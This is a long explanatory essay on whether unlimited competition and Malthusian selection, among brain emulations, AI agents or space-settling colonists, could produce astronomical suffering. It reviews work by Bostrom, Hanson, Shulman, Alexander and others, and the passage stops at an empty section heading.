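# Competition and Malthusian selection as a suffering risk

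## The worry and the ideas behind it

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. Competition is one possible source. If many agents or civilizations compete for a very long time and nothing limits the competition, those that copy themselves and take resources fastest will tend to make up more and more of the world, and happiness, leisure or kindness may be of little use to them. Some writers fear that such a world would hold vast numbers of miserable minds, while others expect a lifeless world or a fairly decent one. The dispute draws on economics, evolutionary theory and ethics, and mostly concerns a future too distant for direct evidence.

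*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) reserves the term "s-risk" for severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". An outcome can meet this threshold while most people live well, if the population is so large that even a small fraction of it in hellish conditions adds up to that much suffering. The paper calls this an astronomical suffering outcome. In a net suffering outcome, lives that are mostly unhappy outnumber lives that are mostly happy at some point in time. In a pan-generational one, the same is true across everyone who will ever live. A classical utilitarian, who weighs total happiness against total suffering, might accept either of the first two outcomes if it came with a still larger number of happy lives, but not the third.

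DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts suffering risks by cause: side effects of some large-scale goal, deliberate harm, and natural processes that no agent directs. Competition mostly risks causing suffering as a side effect. It might also lead to deliberate harm, since DiGiovanni suggests that selection pressures like those that made humans vengeful could make artificial agents vengeful too.

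A multipolar world has several independent powers, none of which can set rules for all of them. Its opposite is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says this power could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a government, but Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, would also count a stable alliance of leading powers or even a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement.

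A population is in a Malthusian condition when it has grown until average income is at subsistence, meaning only enough to survive and reproduce. The term comes from Thomas Robert Malthus, who published his essay on population in 1798. Rich countries are far above subsistence because, as Bostrom (2009) explains, economies have grown faster, and populations more slowly, than Malthus expected. Over the three decades before that work, the world economy grew by about 3% a year, while population growth had fallen to just over 1%. At those rates, income per head rises by a little under 2% a year. The gap between economic and population growth depends on people wanting few children and taking a long time to raise them. An emulation, or em, is a hypothetical working software copy of a particular human brain, and copying one would take neither pregnancy nor childhood. Bostrom (2004) estimates that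 a population of ems could double in days or less, far faster than any economy on record has grown.

### How selection works

Selection is the process by which types that copy themselves or gain resources faster come to make up more of the whole. It requires no malice and no plan, and a small difference is enough. Say one type of agent holds 1% of all resources and grows by 3% a period, while another holds 99% and grows by 2%. Each period multiplies the ratio of the small holding to the large one by 1.03/1.02, or about 1.0098. The two are equal once that factor has compounded to 99:

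(1.03/1.02)^n = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02) ≈ 471

After another 471 periods, the original shares have reversed and the faster type holds 99%. The whole reversal takes more than nine centuries if a period is a year, but about two years and seven months if a period is a day, which is conceivable for software.

In this example, the slower type's holdings still grow about 11,000-fold by the time the two are level. Bostrom therefore distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted": losing one's resources and dying out, or surviving with an ever smaller share of the total. He regards even survival with a shrinking share as a disaster, because the rest of the resources could have been put to better use. The slower type avoids dying out only while there are new resources to find or it can defend what it has. If the total is fixed, any growth in the faster type's share reduces what the slower type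 holds.

The advantage also has to pass from one generation to the next. Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" illustrates this with the Quiverfull movement, whose Christian members aim to have as many children as they can. The movement's writers calculate that if they start at 2% of the population and average eight children while everyone else averages two, they will be half the population within three generations. But Alexander points out that, by the movement's own figures, 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull families lost children at that rate, only 1.6 of every eight would stay, too few to replace their two parents, and the movement would shrink. Software copies start out identical to the original, so an em lineage might lose its advantageous traits far less often. It could still change through learning and experience, which is one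 form of value drift (unplanned change in what an agent, lineage or society cares about).

### From selection to suffering

The argument that selection leads to misery depends on four additional claims, any of which could be false.

1. Competition eats up the surplus. Numbers, or spending on the contest itself, rise until agents have nothing left beyond what survival and expansion cost. This fails if something holds copying back, or if some agents keep a secure income that rivals cannot bid away.
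2. Care for welfare is a handicap. Agents who spend on their own wellbeing, or on anyone else's, lose ground to agents who don't. This fails if contented minds work better, if decency wins allies, or if caring agents can match their rivals now and do their good later.
3. The minds that remain suffer. This fails if the winners feel nothing at all, or if they mostly like their lives.
4. There are astronomically many of them. This fails if civilization stays small, or if it turns little of its matter and energy into minds.

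The conclusion requires all four claims to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about 6%. At 80% for each claim, the figure is 41%. Even 6% would be a lot for a risk this large, so these figures are not a reason to dismiss the worry. But a strong case for the claim about surplus, which has the most literature, supports only part of the argument.

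### An empty future and a miserable one

Competition could destroy everything we value without causing suffering, because a future can lack everything bad as well as everything good. The claim that the remaining minds suffer is the one readers most easily take for granted, because "competition destroys everything we value" sounds as if it covers suffering too. Sotala and Gloor illustrate the difference with a scale on which a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and never existing as 0. A universe of unconscious machines scores zero however busy it is, so it is not a suffering risk, which requires a great many lives below zero.

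Much of the literature supports only the claim that competition could leave a future without value, rather than one full of suffering. In a 2004 paper that is an early and careful statement of the evolutionary worry, Bostrom concludes that competition could gradually eliminate all the forms of being we care about. In one of his scenarios, society is technologically brilliant but "uninhabited", with no one whose welfare matters. In the other, the workers may be conscious, but Bostrom objects to the drudgery and the loss of love, play and art. He calls that world radically impoverished, which is a weaker claim than saying it is full of suffering.

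How much this matters depends on one's ethics. Someone who thinks the universe ought to be full of happy people would consider an empty future a catastrophe and a miserable one worse. But DiGiovanni describes a view called the Asymmetry, on which creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. On that view, an empty future is bad only to the extent that it harms those who already exist. Both worries start from the same premises about competition, but a future without consciousness contains no suffering, so the stronger the argument that competition eliminates consciousness as a waste of resources, the less reason there is to fear competition as a source of suffering.

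Sotala and Gloor argue that unguided development could eventually produce massive suffering, not just a loss of value. On their account, competitive pressure pushes a civilization in directions that are effectively random with respect to welfare. Random changes are more likely to spoil the things humans value than to improve them, since many conditions have to hold at once for a life to go well. Bad experiences also affect a human mind more strongly, and for longer, than good ones. They say these considerations suggest massive suffering but don't guarantee it, and they are right to be cautious. Randomness is a much better reason to expect a future that isn't good than to expect a bad one. The argument for suffering therefore depends mostly on the asymmetry in human psychology, which minds shaped by long selection for something else may not share. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also leaves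 the question open, treating a valueless world and an actively terrible one as separate hypotheses about where unlimited competition ends.

### How many minds

The usual figure for the number of minds at stake around a single star is 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), which comes from a calculation in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom took an estimate that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 operations a second using a star's resources, and a typical estimate that a human brain performs 10^17 operations a second or fewer. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^25 human-sized minds running at the same time, more than a million billion times the number of people now alive. For the Virgo Supercluster, which has roughly 10^13 stars, the total is 10^38.

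The calculation assumes that simulated brains have experiences and relies on a kind of molecular engineering that exists only in outline. Bostrom also gives a figure that doesn't depend on simulated brains having experiences: ten billion biological humans around an average star, or 10^23 in the supercluster. This total is smaller by a factor of a million billion, but Bostrom says that the exact numbers do not matter so long as they are huge. That seems fair for suffering risks. If one in a billion of the 10^25 digital minds around a single star lived in torment, there would still be more than a million sufferers there for every person alive today.

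Bostrom, who was writing about what is lost by delaying space settlement, also assumes that these future lives would be worth living. He reasons that any civilization advanced enough to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a decent life. Sotala and Gloor reply that a civilization able to provide those conditions might not do so. Their examples include factory farming and hunger in a world that throws away a third of its food.

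The figures also estimate how many minds the resources could support, not how many anyone would choose to run. In a comfortable civilization, the second number might be far smaller. But a Malthusian population grows until it reaches the limit of its resources, so anyone who accepts the claim about surplus has some reason to treat the figures as a forecast. That reason doesn't hold if the most competitive use of a star is something other than many human-sized minds, such as a few enormous minds or a great deal of unconscious machinery.

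### Competition that everyone regrets and competition that somebody wants

Alexander's essay has strongly influenced how people discuss these ideas. Alexander asks why the world contains so much that nearly everyone dislikes, and attributes it to a pattern in how competition works. When competitors are fighting over one thing, some get a chance to gain an edge by sacrificing another value. Those who take it prosper, and the rest must follow or disappear. In the end, everyone's relative position is roughly the same as before, but the value is lost. Alexander calls this pattern Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice. In one illustration, the rats on an island multiply until they reach its limit of ten thousand. A sect gives up art to spend more time scrounging for food, slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art.

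The essay lists what has held the process back so far: spare resources, physical limits (exhausted slaves do less work), markets and elections that reward pleasing people, and coordination. Alexander expects technology to weaken most of these. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* answers that this pessimism depends on assuming wholly selfish behaviour, and that going from 100% selfish to 95% would do much to let niceness win. That may hold for a society of people who already trust one another, but over very long periods even a small sacrifice matters. If giving away 5% of what one would have reinvested lowers growth from 3% to 2.85%, a wholly selfish group that starts with 1% of the resources catches up after about 3,150 periods. To stay ahead, the generous have to get something back, in trust or in allies.

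Carlsmith instead complains that the essay does not adequately separate two problems that have different solutions. In the first, competition leaves every party worse off than some available alternative. For example, two rivals build large arsenals out of fear of each other, when both would rather have small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. Neither wants this result, so a binding agreement would solve the problem, and Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make such agreements easier to reach and to trust. In the second, competition favours an agent that wants the result everyone else dreads. The standard example is a "locust", which wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. It would not prefer a slower, less wasteful race, so there is no treaty to offer it, and setting a good example by holding back achieves nothing. The remaining option is to stop such agents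 from arising or from growing strong enough to matter, and Carlsmith finds the powers this would require frightening in their own right.

Alexander's examples mix the two. Countries in an arms race would welcome mutual disarmament. A cancer cell has no stake in a bargain with the rest of the body, and a rat that never cared for art loses nothing when art disappears. The essay's summary, that everybody ends up worse off, fits the countries but not the rat.

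Suffering can also arise in a way that fits neither description well, because an agreement protects only those whose interests some party to it represents. People slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, according to a United Nations estimate that Sotala and Gloor cite. The farmers do not seek the animals' suffering the way a locust seeks to consume, and they are not all losing a contest they would like to end. If they agreed on prices and quotas, the animals would be no better off unless some party to the agreement cared about them.

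## The case from an economy of copied minds

The economic version of the worry starts from the fact that present wealth is unusual. In rich countries, couples have far fewer children than they could feed, and welfare programmes would keep the children alive even if couples had more than that. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that human desires evolved under older conditions and don't maximize reproduction under present ones. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could. Few men do this, because people evolved to want sex and to care for the children they have rather than to want descendants in the abstract.

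Population growth is limited because many people want small families and because humans reproduce slowly. Bostrom expects the first limit to disappear eventually, even without new technology, as people who want many children pass that attitude on. Hutterite women, whose Anabaptist sect regards high fertility as a blessing, have about nine children each. The second limit is harder to overcome. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) points out that economic growth may soon exceed the fastest rate at which humans could have babies. Income per head would then keep rising however many children people wanted, at least until someone invented artificial wombs or raw materials ran short.

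Copying removes both limits on population growth. An em's copy (early writers say "upload" for em) is an adult worker from its first moment, so ems can reproduce as fast as money and the supply of computers allow. A general lack of interest in offspring no longer limits growth either, because a few exceptions are enough to sustain it. Suppose that one em in a thousand wants copies of itself, that its lineage doubles every month, and that the other 999 never copy themselves. After ten months, the lineage has 1,024 members and is the majority.

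Output couldn't keep pace with growth like that. If output doubles in a year, which would be extraordinarily fast by past standards, and population doubles every month, then after a year there is twice as much output to share among 2^12, or 4,096, times as many ems:

income per head after one year = 2 / 4,096 = 1/2,048 of its starting level

Incomes couldn't follow this path for long, because they would stop falling at subsistence. An em that can't pay for its hardware can't run. Copies also need computers, and factories may not double the supply every month. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, puts growth in effective computing power at more than tenfold a year. If the number of minds grew tenfold a year and output still doubled annually, income per head would fall much more slowly, but it would still drop to a fifth of its starting level after one year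 and to 1/125 after three. Bostrom argues that settling space wouldn't help for long either, because even expansion at the speed of light adds resources only polynomially, and exponential growth eventually overtakes that.

A government that guaranteed every em an income would go bankrupt if copying stayed unrestricted. Suppose it promised each em just 1% of the initial average income. If the population doubled every month and output every year, the payments would equal total output in a little over seven months, then keep doubling relative to output about once a month. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) calls such a population's claims on public money "effectively insatiable". Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as described in the online reading-group summary *Superintelligence 17*, suggests requiring anyone who creates a new mind to support it with their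 own money. That would keep the government solvent, but a lineage willing to give each copy very little could still afford more copies than a generous one.

### What competition might strip away

Poverty alone doesn't remove everything people value, since poor societies have always had songs and friendships. Bostrom's argument also depends on the claim that agents living near subsistence have to adopt the most efficient way of working, whatever it turns out to be. He describes two forms this could take.

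In the "mindless outsourcers" scenario, engineers learn to separate an em's mental abilities into modules and connect them with modules from other ems. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more, and the standard spreads. An em first rents arithmetic from a specialist firm because that is cheaper than being good at it. Then it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally a module that makes its personal decisions. Ems who insist on doing their own thinking spend time on what is now a hobby, while their competitors spend that time working. The result is a large, productive system of modules that may contain nobody who benefits from it.

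Whether this happens depends on what size of mind works best. If an arithmetic module has to be tailored to a particular language module, and both to the same decision-maker, then bundles of modules about as complex as a human mind may be the most efficient. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it, because the human mind may be a good design only for neurons, which nobody can copy at will or wire directly into another brain. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) lists our present inability to outsource thought among the limits that have protected human nature so far. If the modules feel nothing, nobody in this future suffers, so the second scenario matters more for suffering risks.

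That scenario is "all work and no fun". The workers stay conscious, but they no longer do things for their own sake. Bostrom argues that people enjoy jokes, sport, philosophy and conversation because these tastes helped their ancestors to reproduce, and nothing guarantees that the tastes will remain an advantage. The fittest life might consist of repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Ems who worked through their evenings would slowly replace ems who took them off. A mind adapted to such a life might not find it wretched, even though it sounds so to a human reader.

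Play and art might survive as signals of ability. Biologists explain many extravagant traits as signals that are hard to fake. Only a fit peacock can grow an enormous tail, for example, so peahens can judge his fitness by it. Ems might write poetry for the same reason, to prove that they have ability to spare. Bostrom is sceptical. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which ems don't need because they reproduce by copying. They could also prove their qualities with less effort by letting an auditor inspect them, much as lenders now check bank statements rather than look for expensive watches. And some displays aren't worth preserving, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

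The point about auditors drew a fair objection in the discussion below *Superintelligence 17*. Suitors could already show each other audited statements of their wealth and fitness, but they don't. One reply was that showing someone a bank statement reveals poor social skills, whereas good taste demonstrates culture as well as money. This is some reason to expect display to last among ems who judge one another as humans do, but a weaker reason to expect it among minds that can inspect each other directly.

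Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake "eudaemonic". Whether they would die out or only hold a shrinking share of resources depends largely on how secure their property is. If it is secure, they could live on indefinitely as a comfortable minority. Bostrom doubts that they could keep it forever, because more productive rivals might take it by force or lobby for laws that transfer it piece by piece. Their survival matters a great deal to them but makes less difference to the total amount of suffering, which depends mostly on how the resources they don't own are used.

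### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson's 1994 article explains why wages would fall even if most ems disliked the idea of being copied. Imagine an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. An investor offers to pay for a copy. The copy would start without her job, spouse or possessions, so she agrees only if she thinks it would find its life worth living. That depends on whether its wages and any starting money would cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can even start in debt and repay the investor for its hardware.

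By the same reasoning, she keeps agreeing to more copies until lawyers' wages have fallen to the lowest level she would accept. Other lawyers may want higher wages, but they can't charge more than her copies do. The profession grows, but many of its former members have no work, and a large share of working lawyers are copies of her. The same happens more slowly in trades that no em has learned yet, because investors can also lend the cost of training.

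In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson described the resulting wage as the sum of three costs:

w = h + T/n + p

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training an em for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and p is the extra amount needed to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of work. With enough copies, training costs almost nothing per worker. If training costs as much as a million days of hardware and is spread over a million copies, it adds the cost of one day's hardware to each copy. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once ems of 1,000 different people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Talent would no longer earn a premium, because a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. In a passage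 quoted by Econlib, the book gives the example that employers would hire more lawyers relative to janitors than they do now, since lawyers would no longer cost so much more.

Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one human. Their members would be about as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic champions, and would work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. Selection would act on their values as well as their abilities. As wages fell, the population would increasingly consist of people who, in the words of Hanson's earlier article, "value life even when life is hard". Investors would speed up this change by seeking out candidates with the most extreme and pliable values, because they would be the most likely to repay a loan. Hanson mentions that experimenters could also try the equivalent of drugs or even torture on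 a copy, then start again from the saved original. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), objects that selection would favour docile, "robot-like" workaholics.

Hanson argues that, over the long run, selection would favour the em lineages with the highest return on everything they spend, whether on copies, skills or leisure, and not the poorest or most prolific as such. A lineage that copied itself for the pleasure of company would grow for a while and then fall behind, because its copies wouldn't earn enough to pay for more copies. Rest would survive if it improved the next day's work, and friendship would survive if it held a team together. Pleasures that cost more than they earn, which he calls "frills", would disappear. This claim is more precise than Bostrom's picture of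 endless drudgery, and milder, since it leaves room for productive enjoyment.

"Spurs" would do most of the work. These are copies that an em makes for a single task and that end or retire when they finish it. Many spur tasks would take about an hour of experienced time. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although what a spur learns goes unused afterwards. Competition favours ems who regard the end of a spur as forgetting an afternoon, because those who regard it as death will turn the work down. The result could be enormous numbers of very short lives. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that these numbers add to the harm, even when the lives are pleasant, if death is bad in itself or if dying young is bad for someone who could have lived long.

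The surplus goes to whoever owns the things copies need. Hanson argues that wages would make up a larger share of world income than they do now, but ems would immediately spend most of their wages on hardware, energy and cooling. Although humans would have to retire, he says in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that they would be rich as a group and quickly get richer. This follows if they own land, shares or the funds that lend to ems. People who have only their ability to work would get none of this wealth, so he advises people to diversify before ems arrive. He would rather tax ems than ban them, but he notes that such a tax would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich if every copy counts as a person.

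Hanson believes that most ems would be glad to exist, but he warns that the theft of a single copy of an em could lead to millions of illegal copies "tortured into working as slaves", and that torture would leave no physical trace. *The Age of Em* adds that slavery would bring little profit when free ems already work for about the cost of their hardware. That is a good reason not to expect mass slavery for profit, but it would not deter an owner who wants to hurt a copy.

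### Groups that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that individuals who care mainly about themselves would lose to groups whose members don't. He calls a group of related brain emulations (ems) a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. Because nobody works equally well all day, such a group can save an em's state when the em is rested, interested and at its most productive, and start a fresh copy from that state for every short job. When the job is done, it deletes the copy and gives the hardware to the next one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour. Self-concerned ems couldn't match that output, because they would try to escape deletion.

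Deletion also lets a group improve its workers by trial and error. It could put thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of training, or alter their software to imitate drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, then build the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the subjects impaired or mentally ill. He is explaining productivity, not suffering, but this is one of the clearest links between the two in the argument, because a group can gain a competitive advantage by creating damaged minds in large numbers, so long as a few of the experiments succeed. Quick deletion would shorten their suffering, but a group that wanted to study a change's effects over years would have a reason to let them live.

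Another benefit is loyalty. Experience can change what an em cares about, but a group that regularly replaces its members with fresh copies of a tested original doesn't give their values time to drift, so the members can trust one another without contracts or courts.

Shulman thinks that some people already hold views that would make them suitable founders. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than strict identity, and someone who agrees might see little loss in being deleted when a near-identical copy carries on. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a "teletransporter", which destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. This evidence is only indirect, because the teletransporter question is about a successor rather than a sibling who lives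 on in one's place. But a handful of founders is enough, because when wages barely cover hardware, a lineage with even a modest advantage can bid up the price of computers until self-concerned ems who depend on their wages can't afford to run.

Superorganisms might escape subsistence. If a firm developed a better worker and every copy then reproduced as much as it could, wages would fall and the firm would never recover its costs. A superorganism whose members share its aims can limit its own numbers and keep the profit. So a lineage with a real lead could keep some surplus, at least until a rival caught up. Shulman's first suggestion for how it would spend the money is more experiments.

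A country could protect self-concerned ems by law, but it would then grow more slowly than a country that didn't. Shulman argues that if economies double in weeks, the less regulated country could soon have overwhelming military power. It might also be more willing to fight. He imagines a first strike that would completely destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation killing 90% of the attacker's population. Self-concerned citizens would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace by running new ones on new hardware.

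### From emulations to AI systems

Recent writers mostly apply the argument to AI agents rather than scanned brains. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, describes a future with perhaps trillions of competing AIs. The fear is that competition would erode whatever values developers gave them until they all maximized only power, resources and reproduction, though Beren questions whether competition has that effect. Hanson now applies his own argument to both human-level AI and ems. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, he welcomes Malthusian selection among them as a cure for a human culture that he thinks is drifting into dysfunction.

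Some features of the em economy carry over almost unchanged to AI agents. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that a single successful agent can take many jobs at once, so a large lead in reputation could become a monopoly, much as copies of one lawyer take over her profession in the em economy. It also predicts a market in "micro-tasks" too small to be worth hiring a human, similar to the work Hanson gives to spurs.

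The biggest difference between an economy of AI agents and one of ems is that selection can act on a much wider range of minds. *The Age of Em* assumes that nobody can usefully reorganize an em's mind beyond small adjustments, so the workers stay recognizably human. Hanson expects that era to last only a year or two of calendar time, and in 1994 he found it particularly hard to predict what would happen once people could build human-level AI or substantially redesign brains. An economy of AI agents begins at that point. A developer can train a model to accept hard conditions instead of searching for the rare person who would.

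The line between agents may also blur. Beren notes that AIs could merge, combine their goals or read each other's internal states. An AI could delegate to copies of itself rather than to ambitious generals and corrupt officials, as a pharaoh had to, so organizations could grow far larger than any empire. Beren imagines "super-minds" with highly specialized parts. The speed of light would limit their size, since a mind spread around a star might have only one thought every few minutes. A few such minds would mean far fewer possible sufferers than the 10^25 human-sized minds in Bostrom's estimate, though nobody knows how much a single super-mind could suffer. Competition might return inside a super-mind if some of its parts began to reproduce for themselves, which Beren compares to cancer.

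It is also less certain that AI can suffer. A faithful copy of a human brain gives at least some reason to expect human feelings. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents this uncertainty with an "identity parameter", λ, from 0 to 1. At 0, AI is only a tool, and whatever AI agents consume without human verification is pure loss. At 1, the agents are humanity's descendants, and their consumption counts as welfare. The paper treats λ as something society chooses, which fits suffering risks poorly because whether an AI suffers doesn't depend on how society classifies it. And if a population of AIs is miserable, giving them full moral weight makes the outcome count as worse.

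The starting population also differs. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that ruthless strategies would probably win among AIs drawn at random from all possible designs. But its author expects developers to explore only a tiny fraction of those designs, partly because computing power is expensive. The first superintelligence would then probably be a recognizable descendant of current models. That makes a better start more likely, but it is less reassuring about the long run, because Hanson's and Shulman's arguments require only a few suitable founders, and developers keep altering their models to make them more productive.

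The pressure might take a long time to arrive. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud describes a possibly long period in which people live comfortably while the machine economy keeps doubling, followed by a frightening phase when some basic resource, perhaps land or power, becomes scarce again and humans have to compete for it. *Futures with Digital Minds* lists several things that could slow the growth of a digital population in the meantime, including shortages of computing power and capital, government limits on production, and moral reluctance to create minds. Unlike the slowness of human reproduction, the last two work only if people choose to apply them and keep doing so.

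## The case from a race to settle space

The economic argument depends on agents who share a market and copy themselves until incomes fall. A second argument requires only that nobody owns the cosmic commons, the matter and energy of the reachable universe. If these resources go to whoever arrives first, those who expand fastest may end up with most of them. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models this idea mathematically, mainly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but also as a guide to what humanity's descendants might do.

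### Hanson's model of the frontier

In the model, space is a desert with scattered "oases" such as stars. A "seed" is anything that can fly to an oasis and start a colony there. The colony grows by turning local material into equipment, then uses up what it has built to launch more seeds. Some of these break down or hit dust on the way, and the survivors start new colonies.

The crucial assumption is that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before reaching it. Hanson thinks enforcement would be especially hard against seeds flying at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that colonists have different preferences and pass them on, and that each colony picks its own strategy. Finally, he assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the process has run long enough for small differences to add up.

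The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver safely to the next region is

G = R(s) / (C × A)

Here R(s) is what the colony can spend on seeds after growing for s years, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the trip. If each generation advances a distance x, and its seeds fly at speed v, the time from one landing to the next is T = s + x/v. The lineage's average speed is therefore x/T, and the strategy that ends up at the frontier is the one that solves

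maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

To see why, suppose that seeds fly ten light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years, and that one in a hundred survives. A colony that grows for 100 years can launch 1,000 seeds, so ten survive, and its lineage advances ten light-years every 120 years. A colony that launches after 60 years has only 100 seeds, so one survives, but its lineage advances ten light-years every 80 years. After 12,000 years, the first lineage has travelled 1,000 light-years and the second 1,500, so only the second is at the front, though the first may have far more descendants.

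Any frontier lineage with G above 1 can make the same trade, giving up some offspring for speed. This stops only when G equals 1, because a lineage that went further would die out. So at a stable frontier, an average of one seed from each colony survives to found another, and nearly all the others fail. The model doesn't determine how many seeds each colony launches.

### How long colonists stay and what they burn

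Hanson also derives a condition for when to leave:

1/w = 1/v + m/g

Here w is the speed of the frontier as a fraction of light speed, v is the speed of the seeds, m is the rate at which seeds fail per light-year near the end of their flight, and g is the colony's yearly growth rate at launch. If the frontier moves at a third of light speed, and seeds fly at half light speed and fail at a rate of 1% per light-year, then 3 = 2 + 0.01/g, so g is 1%. A colony growing faster than 1% a year gains more by waiting, because the extra seeds outweigh the delay, and it should launch once growth falls to 1%. In Hanson's main cases, colonists never launch until growth has begun to slow. If the first settlers followed the same rule, they wouldn't leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here was slowing.

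Frontier colonies would spend enormous sums to make seeds durable. If only one plain seed in a trillion would survive a trip, halving the danger at every point along the way would raise the odds to one in a million, so a colony would be willing to spend up to a million times as much per seed.

Such a civilization uses up the material that supports fast growth. For example, Hanson's mailing-list message *Burning Cosmic Commons* (1999) suggests that if seeds grew faster in comets than in asteroids, the wave might leave behind systems with many asteroids and few comets. Stars and large planets might survive almost untouched because they take too long to exploit. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. This weakens the link to astronomical numbers of minds, because Bostrom's figure of 10^25 minds around a star assumes a civilization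 that uses the star's whole output, and frontier colonists would leave long before building such a civilization.

Colonists who fall behind the front have a further problem, which is that other seeds may already have taken the oases ahead of them. The model values a colony by the best prospects it can give its offspring:

value here = the maximum of G × Q × value there

Q is the chance that an arriving seed finds its oasis empty. As Q falls, colonists stay longer at each stop and accept poorer oases, but they keep chasing the front because they inherited their ancestors' preferences. Eventually growth at the remaining sites is too slow to be worth a stop, so Hanson's model leaves large quiet regions full of unused material.

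The biggest gap in the argument, as he admits, is that slower colonists with other tastes could follow and use what the first wave leaves behind. He notes that a second wave moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would have covered less than half as much volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49. This limits the slower colonists' effect at any given moment, but not forever. By 1999 he accepted that third and fourth waves might follow, and that long-lasting life would eventually fill everything in.

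### Before the race and behind the front

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) uses the model to describe our descendants a million years from now. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of those descendants, so the scenario is worth taking seriously but is not a forecast.

Whether the race happens depends on how well people coordinate when competitive settlement first becomes possible. A strong and stable government could, in principle, ensure that all colonists had nearly the same goals, and if they all wanted to expand slowly, expansion would be slow. While the economy near Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, a group that expands ahead of the others gains little, because richer and more advanced expeditions can overrun it later. Once growth and innovation slow, later expeditions lose that advantage. When enough colonists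 with different aims are far enough away, nobody behind them can threaten or reward them.

Combined with the 1998 result, this is worrying because colonists have most reason to leave once growth slows, which is also when those at home start to lose the power to stop them. Any agreement would have to come earlier. Similarly, the researcher Anders Sandberg told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that all humans now live on or just above one planet, and that we might want to settle some rules for all our descendants before they are too dispersed to coordinate.

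Hanson expects life on the frontier to be as hard as it is for most wild plants and animals today, or as it was for most humans through history. He expects colonists to give up any luxury that would slow their growth or their seeds. Those who fall behind would take more risks, choosing to launch a seed that might fly much faster or much slower over one that is certain to fly at a moderate speed.

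Some colonists might drop out of the race. A lineage can stay competitive for a long time while occasionally leaving a tiny fraction of its resources at oases far behind the front, and the people left there could develop what remains. Hanson now thinks this likely, and says it would make the interior lively and full instead of dead and empty. The settlers would also be hard to dislodge. He assumes that holding resources is much easier than seizing them, because an invader has to ship its forces across interstellar space. The settlers could live in almost any way, since selection at the front acts only weakly against leaving people behind and hardly at all on what they do afterwards.

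### Whether anyone suffers

The model has variables for growth, cost and failure but none for experience, so the same equations would describe a colony of people or an unconscious machine that builds copies of itself. Given its assumptions, the model is a good argument that selection favours speed and that colonists use up for travel fast-growth resources they might otherwise have lived on. But it gives no reason to think that anyone at the front is conscious, let alone suffering.

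Hanson says that frontier colonists "can still find value, nobility, and happiness", because a tough life is all they have known. The model supports this opinion about psychology no more than it supports the opposite one. Seeds fail at a high rate, but most of the losses might be of inert hardware, because a seed gains little from keeping a mind running during a long flight.

The interior matters more for suffering risks because, in the long run, most of the settled volume lies far behind the front, and most minds would probably live there. The model is least informative about these minds. They might be descended from generations of ruthless racers, but they would have time and fairly secure resources. They could build something pleasant, or multiply until they reached subsistence, as in the economy of copied minds. It also matters whether agents who care about welfare can reach the front.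 Shulman argues that they could keep up, while Jim Buhler, who writes about the values of space-faring civilizations, expects selection to work against them.

### What speed costs

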